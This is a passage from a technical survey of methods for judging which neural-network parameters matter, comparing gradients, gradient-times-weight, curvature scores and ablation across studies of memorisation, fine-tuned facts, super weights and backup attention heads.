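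In 2023, a group of researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and stored the change that each training text made to every weight, except those in the large matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. The stored changes took up 882 gigabytes. The researchers had first recorded one change per batch of 20 texts, but they found no visible relation between a batch's contents and the weights it changed, so they separated the gradients by text.

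At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest shifts, about 0.13% of the weights. For each of these weights, they collected the texts responsible and looked for words unusually common there compared with the whole training set. These weights often belonged to the same neuron, so they grouped them by neuron, which gave 46 neurons. They then set each neuron's weights to zero to see whether the model's predictions of the suspected words changed.

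The best example is a neuron in the last layer that shifted sharply whenever the training text contained "war". Ablating this neuron changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 places where the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation. The neuron's activity on "war" looked unremarkable, so someone who studied only the finished model's activations would probably have missed it. This is some evidence that large updates can help researchers find parameters the model uses.

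But the researchers could tie only 23 of the 46 neurons to specific words, often weakly. Ablating a neuron that the recorded updates linked to sport changed just 14% of the predictions of "season". None of the 23 was in the first two layers. Ablating one first-layer neuron changed predictions of 330 words, only eight of which, mostly digits, were linked to it in the recorded updates. The researchers found no way to connect attention heads to particular training words.

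Even the "war" neuron is less specific than it seems. Removing it also changed 56% of the predictions of "brigade", a word the method hadn't flagged. More seriously, the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. All the successes were in the last layer, where removing any neuron may change many predictions. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the size of the updates helped.

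### Passages that language models recite

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They split the effect of each update on the passage's loss into three factors:

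effect = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the gradient of the loss on the passage. The update is the vector that training subtracts from the weights. Alignment is the cosine between the gradient and the update, so an update with positive alignment lowers the loss. A very large update can leave the loss on the passage almost unchanged if its alignment is near zero.

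The results confirm that training overwrites some memorised text. For passages with more than five copies in the training data, updates from other text began to oppose the memorised solution at about step 256, and opposed it more and more until the end of training. Further copies of the passage had to restore it, so the passage's gradient total includes many repairs of the same memory. Memorised passages with five copies or fewer were overwritten little, because updates from other text were on average almost at right angles to the updates those passages needed.

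Training made the largest updates to the input embeddings, the table that gives each token its first vector. When Eichin and colleagues ranked all parameters by their total effect on the memorised passages, the embeddings also dominated the ranking. But setting the top-ranked parameters to zero damaged the model's performance on ordinary text as fast as it removed the memorised passages. They conclude that the embeddings' large scores are a by-product of training.

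Once they left the embeddings out, the scores worked very well. In the model with 1 billion parameters, they added up scores over only the first 2,000 steps, less than 2% of training, and used them to select 0.02% of the internal parameters. Removing those parameters brought the finished model's recitation close to zero. With scores from later checkpoints, removing 0.002% was enough. The smaller removals changed the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. They used random sets of the same size as a baseline and repeated the ablation in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

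This is the strongest evidence that a record of training can show what a finished model relies on. But unlike a plain total of gradient sizes, the scores include the gradient of the loss on the passages under study. The researchers also didn't have Pythia's real updates, so at each checkpoint they simulated a single update on a batch that included the passages. They left out momentum and estimated how the optimiser would have rescaled each gradient. The researchers say the effect of the ablations on other predictions remains unclear.

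Removing a memory doesn't prove that it was stored in the removed parameters. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer also stopped most of the recitation, while raising the loss on other text by about 0.25. The high-scoring parameters, most of which were in attention layers, may be part of a mechanism the model uses for many passages. The layers involved may also depend on the kind of passage. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) links lower layers to text the model can largely guess and upper layers to text it has to recall.

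In an experiment in *Memorization Sinks*, the researchers controlled where training wrote repeated passages. They divided the neurons of each MLP block into two groups and blocked part of the gradient, so that repeated passages could change only the weights of the first group and all other text could change only the weights of the second. Switching off the first group raised the loss on new text, and the damage grew as training went on. The second group had learned while the first was active and had come to depend on its output, so the model's general abilities relied partly on neurons that only the repeated passages had trained. The paper proves that the same thing can happen in a two-layer linear network.

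### Facts added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows a simpler comparison, because researchers can keep the weights from before and after and swap parts of one model into the other. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model, substituting fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens.

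Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge. Using them everywhere except at those two places recovered almost none. In some cases either place was enough by itself. The model could attach the new fact to the actor's name while reading the name, or look the fact up at the end. An experimenter who removed the new weights at only one place could wrongly conclude that they didn't matter.

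In Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, the question is which weight changes a model uses when it draws a conclusion from a new fact. Fine-tuning changes every component, but they expect only some of the changes to matter for a given question. To find them, they ask how much the correct answer's score R, such as its log-probability, would rise if one component C received its new weights and the rest of the model kept its old ones. They estimate this with gradients, which to first order means

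score of C ≈ Σ_(i in C) ∂R/∂θ_i · (θ_i(new) − θ_i(old))

This is close to Eichin and colleagues' product, except that it treats all of fine-tuning as one step. A component scores highly only if training changed it and the answer depends on that change.

Which components score highly depends on the question. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and someone asks which language people speak in John Doe's city. The model has to retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for its later layers to derive "Japanese", so the useful changes are in the early and middle MLP layers. Suppose instead that it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and someone asks who is the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The early layers are needed to identify the city as Tokyo, so the useful changes are in the late layers.

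Feng and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning only some of the layers. Training the early layers alone let the model answer the first kind of question but not the second, and training the late layers alone did the reverse. Ordinary fine-tuning writes the facts into both sets of layers, so we can't tell from a list of the layers that changed most which copy the model will use to answer a particular question.

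### Memorised material where average gradients are small

Mislabelled images produce large gradients while a network is learning them. In a finished model, an average over many examples can instead underrepresent them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices into directions, which are combinations of weights that move together. They ordered the directions by curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. They estimated curvature from products of gradients and products of activations, averaged over about 20 million tokens.

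Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues point out that each memorised example has its own sharply curved direction, which looks flat when averaged over a large dataset because hardly any other example uses it. Directions that many examples share keep a moderate curvature in the average. In one layer of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

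Removing the flattest directions made the model recite far less of its training data, including passages that weren't targeted. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Since the estimate of flatness comes largely from squared gradients, anyone who kept only the directions with the largest average gradients would tend to discard the directions these abilities rely on.

Memorisation can be separated from generalisation in some parts of a network but not in others. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) uses Fisher information, a closely related average of squared gradients, to study a network trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of random noise, which the network could only memorise. Keeping only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer preserved almost all of the accuracy on the photographs, but reduced accuracy on the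 noise images to below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the researchers added directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

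## Small steps, proportional changes and removal

In several of the experiments above, researchers chose parameters by their gradients and then zeroed them to check the choice. But a gradient gives the effect of a very small step, and zeroing a weight of 3 is a step of size 3. Which parameter changes the output most depends on which changes are treated as equal. Three choices are common, and each has a first-order estimate, which treats the output as a straight line around the current weights. Here g_i is the output gradient ∂f/∂θ_i.

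| Change to weight θ_i | First-order estimate of the change in the output |
|---|---|
| Add a small fixed amount δ | δ · g_i |
| Increase it by a small fraction ε of its value | ε · θ_i · g_i |
| Remove it (set it to zero) | −θ_i · g_i |

The second and third rows both use the product θ_i · g_i (gradient times weight). In the four-weight model from the first section, this product is 3 for B, 2.4 for C and 0.3 for D, so B ranks first for both proportional changes and removal, although a fixed step in C changes the output most. The removal estimates are exact because that model's output is a straight-line function of each weight.

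The rankings can disagree much more when a signal passes through several weights in a row. For example, in a network with three layers, one weight per layer and no nonlinearity, the output is f = w1 · w2 · w3. If the weights are 10, 0.1 and 1, the output is 1, and the derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
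| Gradient | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Effect of adding 0.01 | +0.001 | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| Effect of a 1% increase | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Effect of removal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

w2 is 100 times as important as w1 if importance is measured by gradient, but only 1/100 as important if it is measured by size. All three are equally necessary, however, because setting any of them to 0 makes the output 0. In a product like this, the gradient for each weight is inversely proportional to the weight, so the smallest weight always has the largest gradient.

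The gradient is still the right measure for some purposes. A step of gradient descent on f would move w2 the most, because w2 has the largest gradient. Fixed steps are also useful for describing rounding. If an engineer rounds a group of weights to the same evenly spaced values, the errors are of similar size for large and small weights, so fixed steps describe the change better than percentages do.

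### Changing the gradients without changing the model

Gradient rankings also depend on how a network divides scale between its layers. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives this rule for a single neuron.

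Suppose a neuron receives the input 1 through a weight of 2 and passes its output on through a weight of 3. The result is 6, and the gradients are 3 for the incoming weight and 2 for the outgoing one. Multiplying the incoming weight by α = 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 changes them to 20 and 0.3. The result is still 6, and every other prediction is also unchanged (an input of 2 gives 12 in both versions). But the gradients are now 0.3 and 20. The incoming weight had the larger gradient before the change, and now the outgoing weight's gradient is about 67 times as large as the incoming weight's.

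Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to argue against a popular explanation of why trained networks work on new data, which is that training finds flat regions, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move. They prove that rescaling divides the gradients of the incoming weights by α and multiplies those of the outgoing weights by α. Rescaling can also make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the network's predictions on new data. Curvature alone is therefore as arbitrary a measure of importance as the gradient.

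Gradient times weight doesn't have this problem. In the example, it is 6 for both weights before and after rescaling, and removing either weight lowers the result by 6 in both versions. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves more generally that, for ReLU and similar neurons, the sum of gradient times weight over a neuron's incoming weights and bias equals the sum over its outgoing weights. This is because increasing the incoming weights and bias by 1% has the same effect as increasing the outgoing weights by 1%.

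Many current language models don't use ReLU. Their MLP blocks are often gated, meaning a neuron's activity is the product of two weighted sums, one that passes through a nonlinear function and one that doesn't. Multiplying the weights of the sum that doesn't by α and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by α also leaves the model's output unchanged.

Even if nobody rescales the weights after training, a gradient ranking partly reflects how training happened to divide scale between layers, and that division doesn't affect any prediction. Comparing the incoming weights of a single neuron is somewhat safer, because rescaling that neuron changes all of their gradients by the same factor. Rescaling the neurons before it can still change the order of those gradients.

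### Removal and curvature

Removing a weight is rarely a small step, so the estimate may need more than the gradient. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), defined the saliency of a parameter as the change in the training loss that results from deleting it. To avoid deleting every parameter in turn, they estimated the change from a Taylor series. If each parameter moves by δ_i, the loss changes by

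Σ_i (∂L/∂θ_i) · δ_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii · δ_i² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) h_ij · δ_i · δ_j + smaller terms

Here h_ij is an entry of the Hessian. It measures how fast the gradient for parameter i changes as parameter j moves.

Le Cun and colleagues simplified this with three assumptions. They assumed that the effect of deleting several parameters is the sum of the separate effects, so they dropped the terms that involve two different parameters. They assumed that training had converged, so the gradients were zero. And they ignored all terms beyond the second order. Since deletion means δ_i = −θ_i, this leaves

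saliency of θ_i = ½ · h_ii · θ_i²

This score doesn't use the training gradient. A parameter is important if it is large and the loss curves sharply as it moves. Like gradient times weight, the score doesn't change when someone rescales a neuron, because h_ii falls by the same factor by which θ_i² rises. Computing all the h_ii takes about as much work as computing the gradient, whereas the full Hessian had 6.5 million entries even for the paper's small network.

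They tested the scores on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion did so badly that its curve wouldn't fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in the loss was accurate for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the actual loss rose faster. Le Cun and colleagues blame interactions between the deleted parameters and, once the deletions reached the larger weights, the terms beyond second order. (With retraining after the deletions, the network performed almost as well with 60% of its parameters gone.)

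The product example shows how much interactions can matter. Removing either w1 or w2 alone lowers the output by 1, so adding the two effects gives −2, but removing both lowers the output by only 1. The interaction term accounts for the difference, because h_12 equals w3, which is 1, and multiplying it by the two steps of −10 and −0.1 gives +1. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced a rival method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticised Optimal Brain Damage for leaving these terms out. It also warned that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, because a network may need some small weights to keep its error low.

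For a single query, the gradient term comes back, because training doesn't bring the query's logit to a minimum. The second-order estimate for removing a weight is then

change in f ≈ −θ_i · g_i + ½ · θ_i² · h_ii

where h_ii is now the second derivative of f.

How well this works depends on the chosen output. In the two-weight model from the second section, the query's logit is linear in w2, so gradient times weight exactly predicts the drop of 2.94 when w2 is removed. The loss is nonlinear in w2, which makes the estimate less accurate. If "yes" is the correct answer, removing w2 raises the loss on the query from 0.05 to 0.69, a rise of 0.64. The gradient term predicts a rise of only 0.15, and adding the curvature term brings the estimate to 0.35.

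In the saturated example from that section, 1 − ReLU(1 − w·x) with w = 2 and x = 1, both terms are zero, even though removing w lowers the output from 1 to 0. This drop can't be predicted from the curve at w = 2, however much is known about the curve there.

The exact change is the average gradient along the way times the distance moved, as in the formula from *ExPLAIND*:

change in f = −θ_i × (the average of g_i as the weight shrinks steadily to zero)

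In the saturated example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second half. The average is ½, and −2 × ½ gives the correct change of −1. However, every weight needs its own average, and computing one takes more work than removing the weight and running the model again.

Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, try a compromise by averaging each parameter's gradient over a sample of training images and over random parameter values within some distance of the trained ones. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, zeroing the parameters with the highest averages harmed performance more than zeroing random ones. When they computed the averages from images of only one CIFAR-10 class, they could reduce the model's score on that class to zero while keeping an overall score of about 0.60 out of 1.

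These tests mainly use random pruning as the comparison, so they don't show how much the averaging improves on an ordinary gradient. One of the paper's four measures picked out important neurons when the chosen distance was large, but unimportant ones when it was small.

### Weight-adjusted gradients

In large language models, Datta and colleagues tested whether gradient times weight finds important weights that gradients and weight sizes miss. Their score, the weight-adjusted gradient, is

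WAG_i = −θ_i · ∂ℓ/∂θ_i

where ℓ is the loss on test data. It is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if someone removed the weight. A negative score means that removal should lower the loss.

They prove three theorems about the score. The first is that it equals minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the weight's size, a scale on which equal steps are equal percentage changes. The second applies the formula for proportional changes from the start of this section to all weights at once. If each weight grows by a small fraction ε_i, the loss changes by about −Σ ε_i · WAG_i. The third is that, among all sets of small fractional changes with the same overall size (the square root of Σ ε_i²), the loss rises fastest when each weight's fractional change is proportional to minus its score. Weights with positive scores then shrink, and those with negative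 scores grow.

Datta and colleagues use the theorems to explain why removing high-scoring weights is so harmful. But the theorems hold for small changes, and removal changes a weight by 100%.

The researchers tested three language models, LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, which have about 3, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The tasks were writing short programs (the HumanEval and HumanEval+ benchmarks), solving school maths problems (GSM8K) and choosing sensible continuations of everyday situations (HellaSwag). After fine-tuning the models for each kind of task, the researchers scored all the weights in the attention and MLP matrices, set a small number to zero, and measured how many answers were still correct. They compared the effects of removing the weights with the highest and lowest WAG scores with those of removing the weights with the highest and lowest gradients or values.

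Datta and colleagues zeroed about 1,500 weights with extreme WAG scores in LLaMA3.2-3B, or one weight in two million, and accuracy fell close to zero on most of the tasks. Zeroing at most two weights per million also made the other two models collapse. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by gradient or by value did much less damage. This was also true when they ranked gradients and values by absolute size, although there they claim only that gradients and weight sizes don't consistently cause collapse. The gradient rankings used the same data as the WAG scores, so the difference comes from multiplying the gradient by the weight.

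Most of the chosen weights were in the last layer, though in Gemma3-12B they made up only a few thousand of that layer's 224 million weights. The average absolute score was highest in the early and middle layers, so the layer with the most extreme weights did not have the highest average. The average signed score was close to zero in every layer, so by the second theorem, increasing all of a layer's weights by 1% would hardly change the loss, even though the loss is very sensitive to some of those weights individually.

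### Why do the lowest-scoring weights matter too?

Removing the weights with the lowest scores made the models collapse, just as removing the highest-scoring weights did. The lowest scores are large and negative, so by the first-order formula, removing those weights should have reduced the loss. The size of the score helps to find fragile weights, but its sign doesn't predict what removal will do. Removal must be outside the range in which the formula works.

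Curvature may be part of the explanation. Researchers often use the average squared gradient as a substitute for h_ii. The curvature term for removing a weight is then half the average of (θ_i · ∂ℓ/∂θ_i)², which is positive whatever the sign of the score and at least half of the squared score. Weights with large positive or large negative scores therefore tend to have large curvature terms that raise the loss. Interactions among 1,500 removed weights could do further damage, and scores for single weights don't include them. The masking tests can't separate the two causes, because they measure the accuracy of generated answers after many removals rather than the change in loss after each one.

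The collapse also has little to do with any particular prediction. Datta and colleagues show some of Qwen3-4B's answers after zeroing 4,000 weights. Asked to write a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, the model produced empty comments, repeated the function's first lines, or repeated one sentence of explanation, depending on which WAG ranking they had used. With 8,000 weights zeroed, two of the three rankings made the model answer a maths problem about a boy called Greg by repeating a single word or digit. With the third, it wrote fluently but gave a wrong answer, because it split $20 among Greg's three siblings and left out Greg. After the same number of removals by gradient or weight, the model solved both problems. Weights like these support coherent text in general, so they reveal little about why a model gave one answer rather than another.

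WAG scores may be better suited to smaller changes such as rounding. Datta and colleagues kept 5% or 10% of the groups of weights in high precision and rounded the rest to 4 bits. On the programming tasks, LLaMA3.2-3B solved 35.2% of problems on average when they chose the groups by absolute WAG score, 29.7% when they chose by weight size and 29.2% when they chose at random. Choosing by an Optimal Brain Surgeon score gave 34.8%, which is within the run-to-run variation of the WAG result. For Gemma3-12B, all four results were within one percentage point. The comparison doesn't include the plain gradient, so we can't tell from it whether multiplying by the weight helped. The plain gradient is the natural measure if rounding errors are of similar size for all the weights in a group. Datta and colleagues also use WAG scores to choose layers for knowledge editing.

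### Super weights

Other researchers had already found that removing very few weights can ruin a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect from removing just one. When the researchers zeroed a single weight in an early layer of Llama-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the loss rose from about 1.7 to 7.1. When they kept this weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

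Yu and colleagues call it a super weight, and they found between one and six in each of the models they examined, all in the second matrix of an MLP block. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an already unusually large input, producing an enormous number that stays in the running total through all later layers. Because this number appears at the same place and with the same value for every prompt, a researcher can find super weights by running the model on one prompt and looking for a matrix with a spike in both its inputs and its outputs. Restoring the enormous number after removing the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy.

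Removing the super weight from Llama-7B also damages its predictions generally. On the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times as likely.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3, so removal can be compared directly with smaller changes. The best amplification improved accuracy only slightly. For Llama-7B, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on one benchmark and didn't change on another. If the loss were linear in the weight, and removing the weight raised the loss by 5.4, a 10% increase would lower the loss by about 0.5, which would be a huge improvement. The effect of a small proportional change to a super weight is therefore a very poor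 guide to the effect of removing it.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen by size instead and found no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they didn't zero weights chosen by the spike method in those models, so the result is better evidence that size is a poor way to find super weights than that these models have none. They also ran OLMo-1B, one of the affected models, on 1,000 different texts. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes every time, which again suggests that super weights matter for all predictions rather than particular ones.

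Gradients may be better than weight size for finding super weights. For one input, the gradient for each weight in a matrix is the error signal at the weight's output multiplied by the activity at its input. Weights in a row share an output, so the one with the largest input has the largest gradient. Subramanian and colleagues calculate that if a super weight's input is about 1,000 times the average, its gradient is about 1,000 times that of a typical weight in its row, and its curvature is about a million times as large. This reasoning doesn't apply across rows or layers, because their error signals differ.

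*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* deals with models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. It identifies a very small number of experts that are essential to these models.

Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether such important weights are also good ones to train. They fine-tuned only the 100 weights at the top of their list in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about the same as guessing. Training up to 8,192 of the listed weights gave no better result. In a single run that instead trained 4,096 weights chosen at random from the same matrices, excluding the super weights, accuracy rose to 64.2%.

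## Parameters that back each other up

Zeroing a weight and running the model again gives the exact effect of losing that weight alone. The result can still mislead if another weight does the same job. For example, let

f = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so f is at its ceiling of 1. Small changes to a or b leave it there, so both gradients are zero. Removing either weight also leaves f at 1, but removing both takes it to 0. Gradients, gradient times weight and single ablations all rate a and b as useless, although f depends on nothing else. The second derivatives are zero too, so curvature doesn't help.

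The opposite case is a weight c that has the value 0 and multiplies an input of 50. Its gradient is 50, but removing it does nothing because it is already 0. Gradient times weight correctly gives 0 for c, but it also gives 0 for a and b, so it can't distinguish a weight that does nothing from one that has a substitute.

Whether single removals understate or overstate importance depends on how the weights combine:

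| Output | Values | Gradients | Drop without the first | Drop without the second | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(a, b) | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| a · b | 10, 0.1 | 0.1, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single drops add up to the joint drop only in the plain sum. Real models can also behave like the product, where the single drops add up to more than the joint drop. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Cancelling the second pass of three layers one at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to 0.0247 per token, but cancelling all three together raised it by only 0.0081.

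Testing every combination is impossible. GPT-2 XL has about 10^18 pairs of parameters, and two weights may share a substitute with a third.

### Gradient size and ablation in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradients with ablation in transformers small enough to test every component. Each had four layers of four attention heads and one MLP block, for 20 components in total. Ye trained them to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Ye aimed to test each model at a length where it got between 20% and 75% of the lists right.

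The gradient score was the length of the loss gradient with respect to a component's weights, divided by the square root of the number of weights and averaged over 50 batches of the longer lists. For heads, Ye counted only the weights that determine what information a head passes on. The ablation score was how much accuracy fell when Ye replaced the component's output with its average or with zero.

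On reversal, the rank correlation between gradient size and mean-ablation effect averaged 0.72 over nine models trained from different random starting weights. On sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten models. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 and 0.34. The sorting results ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Ye calls the gradient "actively inversely predictive" in the lowest case, but with only 20 components, two unrelated rankings often have a correlation of that size by chance.

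The errors differed by layer. Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a "hidden hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. Across the ten sorting models, 21 of the 40 second-layer heads were bloats and 17 of the 40 last-layer heads were heroes. The average gradient was 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the last. Multiplying the gradients by the weights might have removed some of this difference, but Ye didn't test that.

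Ye then removed components of each kind in pairs. On reversal, removing two heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points and removing two bloats lowered it by 10.1, as the labels suggest. On sorting, the bloats mattered more, even though gradients supposedly overstated their importance. Removing two of them lowered accuracy by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for two heroes.

Ye's explanation is that the bloats back each other up. On sorting, removing one caused an average drop of 3.1 points, while removing them together caused a drop of 43.8. The paper describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but it gets 14 by dividing the joint drop by the average drop for one component. The sum of the separate drops is a fairer comparison, because that is the drop we would expect if the components acted independently. The paper doesn't give the number removed together.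 If it was two, the joint drop is about 7 times the sum. Elsewhere the paper counts 35 bloated heads in ten models, and using that average of 3.5 per model would make the ratio about 4.

Some effect remains. In nine of the ten models, the joint drop was more than four times the average single drop. In the tenth, removing one bloat caused a 9-point drop and removing them together caused a 14-point drop, less than twice as much.

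The pattern Ye found could also arise without backup, because Ye counts a list as correct only if every number in it is right. Suppose a number comes out right whenever a + b is greater than 0.5, and a = b = 1. Removing one weight leaves a sum of 1, so the number is still right, but removing both makes it wrong. This happens because the sum is well above the threshold, not because one weight compensates for the other. Both weights have sizeable gradients, and removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged while removing both has a large effect, as in Ye's results. In min(1, a + b), by contrast, the gradients are zero. Measuring logits as well as accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

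*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model learned in training. It removed the heads that favour the learned answer, both one at a time and all together. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing all 21 of these heads changed some answers, and 85.5% of those did not change when any one head was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Even where the answer stayed the same, removing a single head reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so many of these heads look unimportant only if one counts changed answers.

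Ye's scores are also based on average accuracy on unusually long lists, not on a single prediction, and the models are tiny. Ye leaves testing whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models to future work.

### Backup heads in language models

Researchers first noticed backup in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 on average, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. This compensation is called self-repair. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

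To check that the backups caused the repair, Gong and colleagues held them at their normal outputs after removing the name movers. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

They also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. In max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the gradient for b is zero and removing b doesn't change the output, just as for a weight that isn't connected to the output. b starts to affect the output only after someone removes a. They therefore measure the effect of removing each component before and after removing a known group, and check whether the effect grows.

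They tested how well different methods rank the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above its other heads, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Single ablation scored 0.603, the best gradient method 0.665, and their own method 0.941. A gradient-based estimate did almost as well, scoring 0.938, when they used it the same way, by measuring how much it changed from before to after the removal. The low scores therefore come mainly from examining only the intact model, which is a problem for ablation as well as gradients.

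The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight further models, Gong and colleagues took incomplete circuits (a circuit is the set of components thought to produce a behaviour) and added the heads their method chose. These heads did better than random ones in all eight models, but better than the next most relevant heads of the same type in only five.

Some self-repair happens without backup heads. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) distinguish backup heads from heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to give. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress the name less, which offsets part of the drop in its score. Normalisation can also offset some of the drop, because removing a component often shrinks the running total, and rescaling then enlarges what is left. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda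 (2024) studied ordinary training text rather than only the names task. They found self-repair in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its strength varied from head to head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an ablation releases opposition to the signal that was already present, rather than switching anything on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried about half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They weakened this signal in steps and then reversed it, instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tracked, 68 responded measurably and roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

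If so, ordinary gradients should capture this kind of repair, since a gradient describes a straight-line response. But Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 small, only seven of the ten heads they could test fitted this explanation. Backups like b in max(a, b) may also exist alongside the opposing components.

### Does repair weaken in larger models?

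In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested the names task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared removals that took away the same direct contribution, 0.5 logits, because removing the same number of heads would do different amounts of damage in different models. In the smallest model, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the margin rose by about 0.05 logits. In the largest, the margin fell by 0.38 logits.

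Much of the difference comes from suppression. Suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model has less suppression to release. The other heads also compensate less overall. Backups still matter in the largest model, though. When a test removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution from it, the margin fell by 0.58, but it fell by 0.88 when the researchers also stopped selected backup heads from responding. The positive response was also spread across more heads. One head supplied at least 90% of it in the model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 heads together in the model with 12 billion.

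Net repair also fell as models got larger in OPT, another model family. So on this task, removing a group of heads measures the group's contribution more accurately in larger models. Gupta and colleagues tested only one kind of templated sentence, so this may not hold for other abilities.

### Estimating the effect of patching from gradients

Researchers often replace a component's activity instead of removing it. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt but give one component the activity it had on another, such as the same prompt with different names, and measure how the output changes. The computation needed grows quickly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activities to test in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

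Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

estimated change ≈ (activity on the other prompt − activity on this prompt) · ∂f/∂(activity)

If the replacement activity is zero at every position, the estimate for an attention head equals minus the sum of gradient times weight over the weights that write the head's output.

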